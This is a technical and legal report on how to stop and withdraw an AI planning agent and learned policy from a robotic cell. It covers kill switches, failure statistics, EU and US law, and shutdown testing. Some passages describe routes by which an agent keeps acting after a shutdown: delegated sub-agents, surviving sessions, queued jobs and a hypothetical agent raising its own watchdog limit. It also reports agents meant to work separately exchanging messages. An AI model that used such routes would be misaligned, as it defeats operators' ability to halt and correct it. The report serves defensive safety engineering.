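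Disconnecting the AI can also block warnings to other machines. The Machinery Regulation requires a stop to reach related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. If the example cell's stop signal reaches the conveyor through the same network switch as the planning agent's commands, turning off the switch blocks both. *Stop recovery*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes a separate output that signals an emergency stop to other machines, but this output works only if somebody has set it up. The example cell's "ready" signal avoids the problem because its loss stops the feed. However, a missing signal carries no details, so it cannot alert staff at the next cell that a plate has fallen across the walkway.

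Anyone should be able to stop the cell immediately, but only a few people should be able to restart it, and only after checks. Under ISO 13850, the person pressing an emergency stop should not have to think about the consequences first. Similarly, the Machinery Regulation requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls.

Eide and Holt propose the same asymmetry for an AI's authority. Confirmed deviations reduce it automatically, but only a human review can expand it, because an unnecessary restriction is easier to undo than an injury. They also warn that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems, so the restart must not be delayed indefinitely. A plain on-off switch lacks this asymmetry because the same people can turn it on and off equally quickly.

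An emergency stop alone can leave a robot too easy to restart. On a Universal Robots arm, a person has to release the button by hand, but network commands can then release the brakes and restart the program from the beginning. Someone must first have enabled the network interface and put the robot in remote control mode. Otherwise, according to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server commands*, the robot rejects some commands. *Robot state helper*, from the documentation for the open-source robotics platform ROS, describes a program that can automate the start and the brake release.

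These functions are useful on a production line, but a planning agent with access to them could start the arm a moment after somebody releases the button.

A reboot can clear a fault and destroy evidence in the same step. After a safety fault, a network command can restart the Universal Robots safety system, and ROS's *Dashboard client* strongly recommends checking the error log first. In the example cell, restarting the robot controller would erase any movements still in its buffer. Saving the recorder's six-minute buffer beforehand takes only about ten seconds of a 12-minute recovery, but somebody under pressure to resume production may skip it. A reset button could prevent this only if it made the recorder save its data before the controller restarted.

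### Five mechanisms compared

The table assumes that each mechanism works perfectly and acts alone. "Ending the AI process" and "revoking credentials" refer to the planning agent. The conveyor has its own power supply.

| Mechanism | Stop | Separate | Contain | Recover | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting main power | Yes: the brakes stop the arm, though the spindle may coast | Partly: the agent can still command the conveyor | No: the vacuum pump stops | Partly: a lockable switch isolates the mains but not stored energy | No: the recorder loses power |
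| Emergency stop | Yes: the arm brakes and the drives remove torque | No: the agent stays logged in | Partly: the pump can keep running, but the plate stays in the air | Partly: the stop stays latched, but it is not lockout | No: the button saves no data |
| Ending the AI process | No: the policy and stored jobs continue | Partly: the agent may restart with the same login | No: the plate and clamp are unaffected | No: the machinery stays live | No: the agent's working memory disappears |
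| Disconnecting the network | No: the local policy still directs the arm | Partly: the agent loses access, but the policy does not | Partly: new orders cannot reach neighbouring cells, but warnings may not either | No: the machinery stays live | Partly: local recording continues without the remote server's data |
| Revoking credentials | No: accepted jobs continue | Partly: open sessions and other logins may survive | No: the plate and clamp are unaffected | Partly: the agent cannot log in again, but the machinery stays live | Partly: the login service logs the time but no motion |

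Only the "stop" column contains a full yes. Using all five mechanisms at once would not fill the gaps, and it would create a new problem. The emergency stop can leave the vacuum pump running, but cutting main power turns it off. The cell therefore needs mechanisms that are not on this list, such as a set-down routine and a recorder with its own battery.

Revoking the planning agent's access may not stop the sub-agents it has delegated work to, because they may each have their own login. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual "legal kill switch" for AI agents, notes that stopping an agent may require action on each sub-agent. It also suggests narrowing an agent's permissions where ending them would cause serious loss. In the example cell, the agent could keep its access to status messages but lose the ability to send jobs.

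Speed does not solve the problem either. The same work reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary. That could block the agent's next command, but it would not secure a plate already in the air.

Different people may also control the five mechanisms. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's technology-policy centre CSET, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a switch. This may not be the company that developed or owns the AI. In the example cell, anybody can press the emergency stop and an electrician can open the main switch. But ending the agent's process is up to whoever runs the remote server, and the factory's IT staff control the network and the logins. A night-shift supervisor may be able to reach only the emergency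 stop and the main switch.

### A wrong job while a plate is in the air

Suppose the arm is carrying a plate towards the machining centre at a height of 1.5 m, with nobody inside the fence. The planning agent uses an outdated stock list and sends a job meant for another order. The job redirects the plate to the shared conveyor, which already holds another plate, and schedules the conveyor to start five seconds later. The controllers accept the job because its format is correct and it comes from a valid login.

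Half a second later, the policy turns the arm towards the conveyor. If nobody intervenes, the arm will put one plate on top of the other at 6 s. A supervisor notices the turn and acts at 2 s. The table shows what happens if the supervisor uses only one mechanism.

| Action at 2 s | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut main power | The arm stops, but so does the vacuum pump. The conveyor starts at 5 s, and the plate falls at about 82 s. |
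| Press the emergency stop | The arm stops by 2.45 s and holds the plate. The conveyor also stops only if the integrator has connected it to the button. The wrong job stays in the queue and can resume after a restart. |
| End the agent's process | The conveyor starts at 5 s, and the arm puts the plate on it at 6 s. |
| Disconnect the remote server | The conveyor and the arm do the same, although no further wrong jobs can arrive. |
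| Revoke the agent's login | The conveyor and the arm do the same, and an open session may let the agent send more jobs. |

Ending the process, disconnecting the server and revoking the login all come two seconds too late, because the controllers already have the job. The supervisor may not realise this if the agent's screen has gone blank. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* describes the same problem in office software, where a quiet dashboard can make it seem that the trouble is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

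In a coordinated design, the supervisor would instead press a "withdraw AI" button outside the fence. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 s | The supervisor presses the button, and the recorder marks the time | Record |
| 2.02 s | The command gate rejects the policy's next movement, and the robot controller flushes the rest | Separate |
| 2.05 s | The cell controller freezes its job queue and drops the "ready" signal, so the conveyor does not start | Separate and contain |
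| 2.10 s | A stored routine starts moving the plate to the empty stand, with the vacuum on | Contain |
| 3 s | The proxy closes the agent's sessions and blocks its access | Separate |
| 12 s | The plate is on the stand, the arm is clear of it and the drives remove torque | Stop |
| 62 s | The recorder finishes its extra minute and saves the file | Record |
| Later | A technician deletes the wrong job, inspects the cell and begins the separate restart steps | Recover |

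The arm stops late in this sequence because nobody is in danger and the plate is safer on the stand than in the air. Removing drive torque at 2.10 s would leave the plate hanging.

If somebody stepped into the scanner's field at 7 s, the safety controller would override the set-down routine and stop the arm by about 7.5 s, with the vacuum pump still running. The AI would already have lost its authority, so it could not restart the movement when the person left.

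### When protections fail together

A coordinated design can still fail if one event disables several of its parts. For example, a command gate and a network relay may share a 24-volt power supply. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat define a common-cause failure as a single failure event that affects several components or functions.

Suppose the gate and the relay can each block the policy's commands, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands:

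0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose 5% of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability of a joint failure is the shared part plus the chance that both fail independently:

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about 51 joint failures in a million demands, and shared causes account for 50 of them. Engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. Govardhan Rao and colleagues say the beta-factor model has become the de facto model because IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, considers it.

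Adding a third device of the same kind hardly helps if the shared cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two devices fail together, per million demands | Three devices fail together, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 80% | 800 | 800 |

Instrumentation Tools reports that many plants use a figure between 1% and 5% for approved devices installed with good engineering practice, and that poor practice can raise it substantially. These figures come from industrial process equipment and may not suit AI monitors. The table includes 80% because two cameras that feed the same vision network could share most of their failures.

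The safety consultancy exida gives a formula for two devices when either one can stop the machine. It averages the probability of failure over the time between tests:

PFDavg = (λDN × TI)² / 3 + λDC × TI / 2

PFDavg is the average probability that the protection fails when needed. λDN is each device's rate of independent dangerous failures, λDC is the rate of common-cause failures and TI is the time between tests. The second term is the same as for a single device, so duplicating the device does not reduce it. If each device alone averages one failure in 1,000 demands and 5% of failures are common-cause, the formula also gives a PFDavg of about 51 in a million.

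Engineers can overlook dependencies that redundant systems share. exida's *the importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* gives the example of standby controllers mounted in the same chassis and connected through the same backplane. In the example cell, the integrator should look for shared power supplies, network switches, cabinets and administrator accounts. The UK's NCSC similarly advises running an AI agent, its supporting infrastructure and its model separately where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

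A main power cut can disable the pump, the command gate and the recorder together, which makes it a common cause of failure. An all-in-one shutdown box that runs every function on one processor has the same weakness. Even if its designer had resolved the conflicts between the requirements, a single fault could disable all five functions at once.

### How well the claim stands up

One button can trigger all five functions, but other equipment has to carry them out. ISO 13850 similarly distinguishes the emergency stop device, which a person operates, from the equipment that carries out the stop, which is typically divided into input, processing and output. The standard also allows a predetermined shutdown sequence, so one press can start several actions. But if the vacuum pump has no separate power supply, the plate may still fall when the button is pressed.

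The objection holds for the person at the fence, who should not have to choose between five mechanisms in an emergency, but that does not mean one button should serve every incident. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different switches or combinations of switches, and that broader interventions can cause more disruption. In the example cell, the emergency stop stops the arm with the plate still in the air, whereas the "withdraw AI" button blocks the AI's commands and starts the routine that sets the plate down. The cell also needs automatic triggers in case nobody presses a button.

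A simple cell may need little more than a power cut. One example is a small arm that moves 50 g plastic caps between two trays under a fixed program. Springs close its brakes and gripper, and it has no compressed air, remote agent or shared conveyor. A lockable main switch stops the arm, shuts off its only source of commands and isolates the mains for anyone who goes in, although the drives may hold some charge for a short time. A falling cap is unlikely to hurt anybody. The switch records nothing, but a technician probably doesn't need a recording to find out why a cap fell.

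The claim does not apply to this cell, and its owner would gain little from a command gate or a battery-backed recorder. If the owner connected a remote planning agent, cutting the power would still stop the arm, but the agent could send new commands as soon as somebody restored power. If the arm handled 20 kg plates with a vacuum gripper, cutting the power could also make it drop one.

The most serious objection to using several mechanisms is that a complete shutdown becomes less reliable than any one of them. If a shutdown uses five independent mechanisms and each fails once in 1,000 demands, at least one will fail in about five of every 1,000 shutdowns.

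Extra protections can also cause unnecessary stops. The designer could require two devices to agree before the machine stops, and exida notes that plants typically use this arrangement to reduce false trips. But if either device fails, it can then block a necessary stop. With the same failure rates as before, exida's formula for this arrangement gives about 1,950 missed stops per million demands, compared with 1,000 for one device alone and 51 when either device can stop the machine.

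Eide and Holt raise a related concern that monitoring can become a single point of failure. False signals could force a dangerous stop or hide a real problem. A central computer that coordinated the whole shutdown would have the same weakness.

The effect of a failure depends on how the integrator connects the mechanisms. A failed recorder leaves a gap in the evidence, but it endangers people only if the stop has to wait for the recorder. The safety controller should therefore be able to stop the arm without the recorder, the network or the coordinating computer. The set-down routine, however, depends on the arm, the vacuum and an empty stand. If any of them is unavailable, the routine falls back to a controlled halt and hold. If the vacuum has failed, only the mechanical catch will keep the plate from falling.

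## Which laws and standards apply

Machinery law and AI law both apply to the example cell. Machinery law has regulated stop controls and guards for decades, and it applies regardless of what directs the arm. AI law is newer, and most of its provisions on stopping a system concern online services or the models behind them. The companies involved also have different duties.

| Role | Main duties in the EU | Main duties in the US |
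|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Supplies the arm as partly completed machinery, with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation | Product liability |
| Integrator | Counts as the manufacturer of the finished cell, so it assesses the risks, compiles the technical file and applies the CE mark | Product liability and the purchase contract |
| AI supplier | Has a manufacturer's duties if it sells software that performs a safety function | Mainly the purchase contract |
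| Employer | Provides safe equipment, training and maintenance | Workplace-safety law, including lockout |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Which of the two governs a cell depends on when the finished cell goes on the market or into service. If an integrator hands over two identical cells, one in December 2026 and the other in February 2027, only the second falls under the regulation.

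Both texts require a normal stop and, for most machines, an emergency stop. The regulation adds rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Besides the recording duty described earlier, there are two:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

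A policy that keeps learning during production clearly falls under these rules. Even if a fixed policy does not, the integrator loses little by complying, because the example cell already restricts the arm to positions from which the stored exit routine has a clear path to the stand. That region could serve as the defined movement space.

If a self-evolving machine-learning component performs a safety function, the manufacturer cannot certify it alone and needs an independent assessment body. The AI monitor in the example cell is a borderline case. If the integrator shortens the scanner's separation distance because the monitor is there, the monitor is performing a safety function. If the integrator sets the distances without relying on the monitor, and the monitor can only request extra stops, the integrator has a stronger argument that the monitor performs no safety function, though a regulator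 might disagree.

An employer can become a manufacturer under the regulation without intending to. Suppose a factory buys the cell with a fixed program and later connects the planning agent itself. This is a substantial modification if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a hazard that requires new guards or changes to the safety controls. The factory then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole cell if the change affects the whole cell's safety. An integrator who expects customers to add an agent should say so in the risk assessment and specify what the agent may write to.

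### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

People who say that European law requires a stop button for AI usually mean Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* points out that the act gives no public authority power over that button. The company using the system has a separate duty to suspend use in some circumstances.

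The July 2026 amendment that removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's logging rules also removed it from the direct scope of this article. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. It entered into force three days later. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Most of the high-risk rules apply directly only to products covered by the laws listed in Section A.

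The change was the most contested part of the negotiations. According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament wanted to exempt every regulated product sector from the act, including toys and medical devices, arguing that two sets of rules would duplicate work and add costs. Machinery got the exemption. For other sectors, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes a mechanism that lets the Commission limit the act's application where existing rules overlap with it.

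*EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The August 2028 date matters to the example cell because the replacement rules that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation have to apply by then. Article 14 itself will not apply directly to the cell on that date. For about 18 months before then, the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on self-evolving systems are the main EU rules on learned control in a cell.

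The exemption covers AI in machinery, but not every use of AI in a factory. If the planning agent only schedules plates, it is unlikely to be a high-risk system. If it also assigns technicians to jobs based on their past performance, that use falls under the act's employment category, and Article 14 applies to it from December 2027.

The exemption has little effect on the cell's stopping requirements, because machinery law covers stopping in far more detail than Article 14, which refers to a stop button. It weakens oversight more, because Article 14 also calls for an overseer who understands the system's limits and can override its output, and machinery law has no close equivalent yet.

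### US workplace law and the 2025 robot standards

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It applies its general rules, such as those on machine guarding and lockout, and the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. These duties fall on the employer, not the company that designed the cell, although the court in the Holbrook case let product-liability claims proceed against the line's builder.

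The American robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is the national adoption of ISO 10218:2025, published by a trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation. It is voluntary, but a purchase contract can make it binding between the parties, and after an accident a regulator or plaintiff can cite it as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard. ISO 10218 is also voluntary in the EU. Following it there creates a legal presumption that the machine complies with the regulation, but only once the Commission has cited the edition used in the Official Journal. The integrator should check for that citation before relying on the presumption.

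The 2025 editions absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, the separate specification for robots that work alongside people. They also no longer apply the term "collaborative" to robots, only to applications, because the danger depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. In the example cell, an arm that limits its own force would still swing a 20 kg steel plate with hard edges, so buying a "cobot" would not justify removing the fence.

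The manufacturer and the integrator must now also consider cybersecurity, specifically whether unauthorised access could create a safety hazard. Like the network zones, this requirement protects the cell better against intruders than against a planning agent with a valid login.

Neither part of the standard has a clause heading on learned control. Part 2 covers the task program, a term that fits a stored list of positions much better than a neural network. An integrator can still reasonably apply the general requirements by treating the learned policy as an untrusted source of motion targets and putting every protective function outside it. However, the standard provides no test for deciding whether a policy has been validated enough.

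### Kill-switch bills for frontier models

Politicians have proposed several measures for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The two US federal bills differ on who would control the shutdown switch.

The more detailed one is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The U.S. Congress record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored it, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was its only cosponsor. *The Law of Stop* reported that, as of early October, it had gone to a subcommittee and had not become law.

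Under a draft dated 13 July, the bill would cover companies that offer a model to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. They would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do any of these. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

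The draft's definition of an incident excludes most factory accidents, because unintended conduct by the model would have to kill at least ten people or cause $100 million in damage. But the draft also counts any "loss-of-control scenario", which includes a model altering safety restrictions without authorisation while pursuing a goal nobody intended. The planning agent that raises the watchdog's time limit to increase output might qualify, though probably not if somebody had given it permission to change that setting.

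The other bill is Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy would leave the switch with developers, not the government. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and one senator, Rand Paul, objected. This closed the fast route without a vote on the bill, so the headline overstates what happened. Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for prescription analysis. The worry is fair, because a general duty to install "a kill switch" gives the builder of the example cell no guidance about the plate.

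Neither California's current frontier-model law, SB 53, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives anyone the power to interrupt a model. SB 53 does require reports of serious incidents. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider the disruption this might cause to critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *The Law of Stop*, a survey of forty instruments, does not include the California order that The Indian Express covered, and it found no binding AI statute in the United Kingdom as of July 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and does not mention halting a system.

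### What a model shutdown would do to a factory

The US government has already caused a shutdown of this kind without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lieu argues that this supports his bill, because officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between doing nothing and a global shutdown.

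Suppose the planning agent in the example cell had depended on one of those models. The learned policy runs on a local computer, so the arm would have kept loading plates from the twelve jobs already in the queue until they ran out an hour later. If nobody else could schedule work, a cell running around the clock would have lost nearly 5,500 plates by the time the model was available again.

The consequences would be more physical if the policy itself ran on a remote model. The watchdog would stop the arm, and the stored routine would set the plate down. If all twelve cells used the same model, they would begin their exits simultaneously, at a time nobody in the building had chosen, with the added risks of any wide stop.

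The draft bill would require the company to notify dependent users "to the extent practicable", but it sets no minimum warning period, so the notice could arrive after the model is gone. It would also require the Secretary to consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. A factory should be wary of that option if the switch is automatic, because a different model needs the same checks and approval as any other update before it can schedule work.

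The European Commission has a comparable power under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus's machinery exemption does not protect a factory from losing a general-purpose model this way.

The cell therefore needs a way to work without the agent, such as a simple scheduling program or a panel where a supervisor can enter jobs. The exit plan also needs to cover the loss of the model as an ordinary event.

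### What 1,213 incidents say about missing stops

In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), the systems were not stopped. In the other 241, a company, regulator, court or infrastructure provider usually stopped them. A technical cutoff inside the system did so in only 32.

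In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system with existing means. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but absent. Perez attributes 506 of those 632 (80%) to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology, and on this basis argues that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem.

For robots, his own figures point the other way.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
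|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

An "agentic" system here is one that pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. The 30 technical gaps in that row involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. Perez reports this reversal, but the breakdown was not among his preregistered hypotheses, and eight robots are too few to support a conclusion about factories. The physical-harm row also includes software, with chatbots and similar systems accounting for 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

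The totals depend on how the incidents were classified. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident independently, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had set beforehand. The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, the second figure is 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main finding depends on the choice between missing authority and missing technology, for which no agreement figure exists. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five of them.

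The results depend heavily on one coding rule. The study counts deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although it also records that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. A reader who gave more weight to that technical limit would classify many cases differently. The feasibility scale is also generous. Its "possible but absent" category includes technology that nobody had yet built, so none of the 1,213 incidents was coded as impossible to stop even in principle.

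Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. If the example cell dropped a plate on somebody's foot and the safety controller then halted the arm, the incident would count as unstopped, because the fall took about half a second. The database itself introduces another, perhaps larger, distortion, because a scanner that stops an arm before it touches anyone rarely makes the news.

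Only seven of the forty instruments in the accompanying survey of legal texts contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those (the EU AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam) are aimed at a system in operation. But Perez leaves out laws on existing activities to which AI has been added, such as vehicle codes, and that criterion also excludes the Machinery Regulation. A robotic cell is therefore subject to far more law on stopping than the count of seven suggests, and almost all of it concerns the machine rather than the AI.

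### Which text demands what

No binding text on the list below requires the cell to withdraw the AI's command authority when it stops, or to obtain fresh approval before the AI takes control again. None clearly requires anyone to save the images and action chunks that led to a learned policy's last movements. The integrator therefore has to write these requirements into the cell's specification, and the employer has to ask for them in the purchase contract.

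| Text | Force for the example cell | Stop | Separate | Contain | Recover | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Yes | Partly: limits on task and movement space, if the policy is "self-evolving" | Yes: held loads, stored energy, related equipment | Partly: deliberate restart and lockable isolation | Partly: software changes and some safety decisions |
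| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | No direct application to machinery | Yes | No | Partly: a "safe state", without a definition | No | No |
| US lockout rule | Binding on employers | No | No | Yes, during servicing | Partly: safe entry and restoring power | No |
| ISO 10218:2025 and R15.06-2025 | Voluntary unless a contract requires them | Yes | Partly: single point of control, cybersecurity | Yes: position holding, hazardous energy | Partly: restart interlocks | No |
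| AI Kill Switch Act, July draft | Not law | The model only | Partly: access ends, accepted jobs remain | No: backup systems are only a factor to consider | No | Partly: model weights and telemetry |

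## Testing the shutdown before and during use

After the integrator adds the missing requirements to the specification, someone has to check that the finished cell meets them. Some tests recreate the start of an accident, so everyone stays outside the fence and thick mats cover the floor under the plate.

### A pass criterion for each requirement

| Requirement | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
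| Stop | Put a test piece in the scan field while the arm moves at 1 m/s, fully extended, with the heaviest load the gripper could lift; repeat ten times | The slowest stop is within the time used to position the scanner |
| Separate | Withdraw the AI's permission, then send a harmless command along each of the five paths to the machinery | Every controller rejects the command, even after the agent's server restarts |
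| Contain | Cut the mains power with one plate in the air and another on its way | The catch holds the plate for 30 minutes, the conveyor releases no more plates, and neighbouring machines that can reach the cell stop |
| Recover | Queue a job and fill the action buffer before a stop, then restore power and air, release the button and reset | Nothing moves before the start command, and the AI can command nothing before its separate approval |
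| Record | Cut the mains power in the middle of a movement | Somebody who did not see the test can answer the investigator's seven questions from the recovered file |

Robot makers' measurements indicate which movements the stopping test should use. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* describes triggering the stop when the arm reaches its highest speed. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* specifies a downward movement for the shoulder and elbow joints, where gravity works against the stop. A test that only swings the example arm sideways could therefore underestimate the stopping time. COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a protocol for checking the distance between an arm and a person, requires a device that measures braking distance and stopping time.

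The scanner's distance needs a margin even after ten measured stops. If stopping times vary at random, the eleventh stop has a one-in-eleven chance of being slower than all ten.

Testing separation requires someone to send commands, because an idle agent would appear to pass. Tsipursky proposes a similar drill for telecoms networks in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, withdraws permission halfway through and checks independently that queued actions, delegated tasks and credentials have all ended. In the example cell, the independent check would use a recording of network traffic and the controllers' own logs rather than the agent's screen.

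Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should test agents together. It cites an investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If neighbouring cells have their own agents, those agents should be running during the test, in case one of them sends the conveyor a job on behalf of the agent that has lost access.

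For recovery, Gao and colleagues call for the system to compare its stored record with the scene before issuing a new command. After the stop, a tester can check this by moving the plate 20 cm and leaving the record unchanged. The cell should not resume.

### Withdrawing permission at random

An exit may work whenever the plate is high in the air and fail when it is 2 cm from the fixture, a position nobody thought to test. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the resulting behaviour with the approved exit plan. In the example cell, a trial could run as follows:

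1. A test computer that the AI cannot access chooses a step of the task and a random moment within it.
2. At that moment, it triggers the same input as the "withdraw AI" button.
3. The recorder saves the times of the withdrawal and the first rejected command, the plate's movement and the final state of the cell.
4. A tester compares the end state and the time taken with the exit plan.

Suppose permission ends when the plate is half inserted. The plan requires the plate to be flat in the fixture and clamped within 6 s. If the arm instead pulls the plate out and puts it on the stand, the trial fails even though nothing fell, because either the plan or the stored routine is wrong.

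Choosing moments uniformly at random across the five-minute cycle would leave the short steps poorly tested. If the clamp takes 2 s to close, 300 trials would hit that step only twice on average, with a 13% chance of missing it completely. It is better to divide the trials equally among the seven steps. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, similarly recommends that test data include rare but serious events in proportion to their risk, not their frequency.

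Transitions between steps need extra trials because, for a fraction of a second, the robot controller may record the plate as released while the cell controller still records the clamp as open. A withdrawal during that time could start two incompatible exits. In some trials, testers should also trip the scanner during the set-down, when the arm has to abandon its exit and hold the plate.

Simulation can search for moments when a stop might go wrong before a real plate is at risk. The humanoid researchers did this by triggering stops at thousands of points in a recorded task. The trials on the real cell are still necessary because they include hardware delays that a simulation may leave out.

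### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately breaking or disabling something to find out whether the cell responds correctly.

| Fault | How to create it | Correct response | How a weakness would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Unplug the policy's computer during a movement | The watchdog starts the exit within 100 ms | The arm finishes its action chunk |
| Frozen AI process | Suspend the image processing but leave the rest of the program running | Heartbeats end and the watchdog starts the exit | Heartbeats continue while the arm follows an old image |
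| Stuck relay | Hold the network relay's contacts closed, then disconnect the agent | The other measures block the agent, and an alarm reports the relay | The screen shows "disconnected" while traffic continues |
| Full disk | Fill the recorder's drive | An alarm sounds, and the cell finishes its current plate but starts no other | Production continues and the next recording is empty |
| Wrong clock | Set the robot controller's clock back by 2 s | The cell detects the difference and withdraws the policy's permission | The arm accepts movements 2 s after they expire |
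| Lost shared supply | Switch off the 24-volt supply to the command gate and the relay | Both block the AI's commands | Either one lets commands through |

Testers have to watch the machinery and also check that each fault raises its own alarm. If the relay is stuck, the other measures may still block every command, so watching the machinery alone may not reveal the fault.

Testing six faults in each of seven steps takes 42 tests, and testing every pair of faults in each step would add another 105. Simulation is useful for the pairs because it can introduce combinations that would be difficult or dangerous to create in the real cell.

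### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the cell completes 300 random withdrawals without a failure. If each exit has the same probability *p* of failing, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A convenient approximation is three divided by the number of trials. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

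With a hundred withdrawals a year, a 1% failure rate would still mean one failed exit a year. The evidence for any single step is weaker, because each step gets only about 43 trials, which bounds its failure rate at about 7%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble normal work. Three hundred trials with the same clean plate on the same morning provide little evidence about oily plates or evening light. If engineers repair a fault halfway through, a cautious tester would restart the count, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the cell.

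Performance levels use failures per hour, which are much harder to establish by testing. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To show a lower rate at 95% confidence only by running the equipment, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for one cell. A thousand identical cells could reach that total in about four months. But every cell would have to stay on the same version, and the company would have to check the function regularly, because a scanner with a stuck output can seem to work until somebody enters the cell.

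Engineers calculate the performance level (PL) of a conventional safety function from its parts and structure, and deal with design errors separately through specifications, reviews and tests. This approach is hard to apply to a neural network, which can make mistakes even when no part has failed.

### Relying on a learned component

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 explains why learned components are difficult to test. Training data replace the detailed specification, so there may be no list of required behaviours to check. The network's structure does not match the structure of the problem, so many conventional software tests are ineffective. Adding examples to correct one dangerous behaviour can also change another.

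To show that an AI monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 people entering the example cell, a tester would need about 30,000 independent entries without a miss. At ten entries a day, this would take more than eight years. A database of images could supply the examples much sooner, but the result would apply only if the images were similar enough to the monitor's input in the factory.

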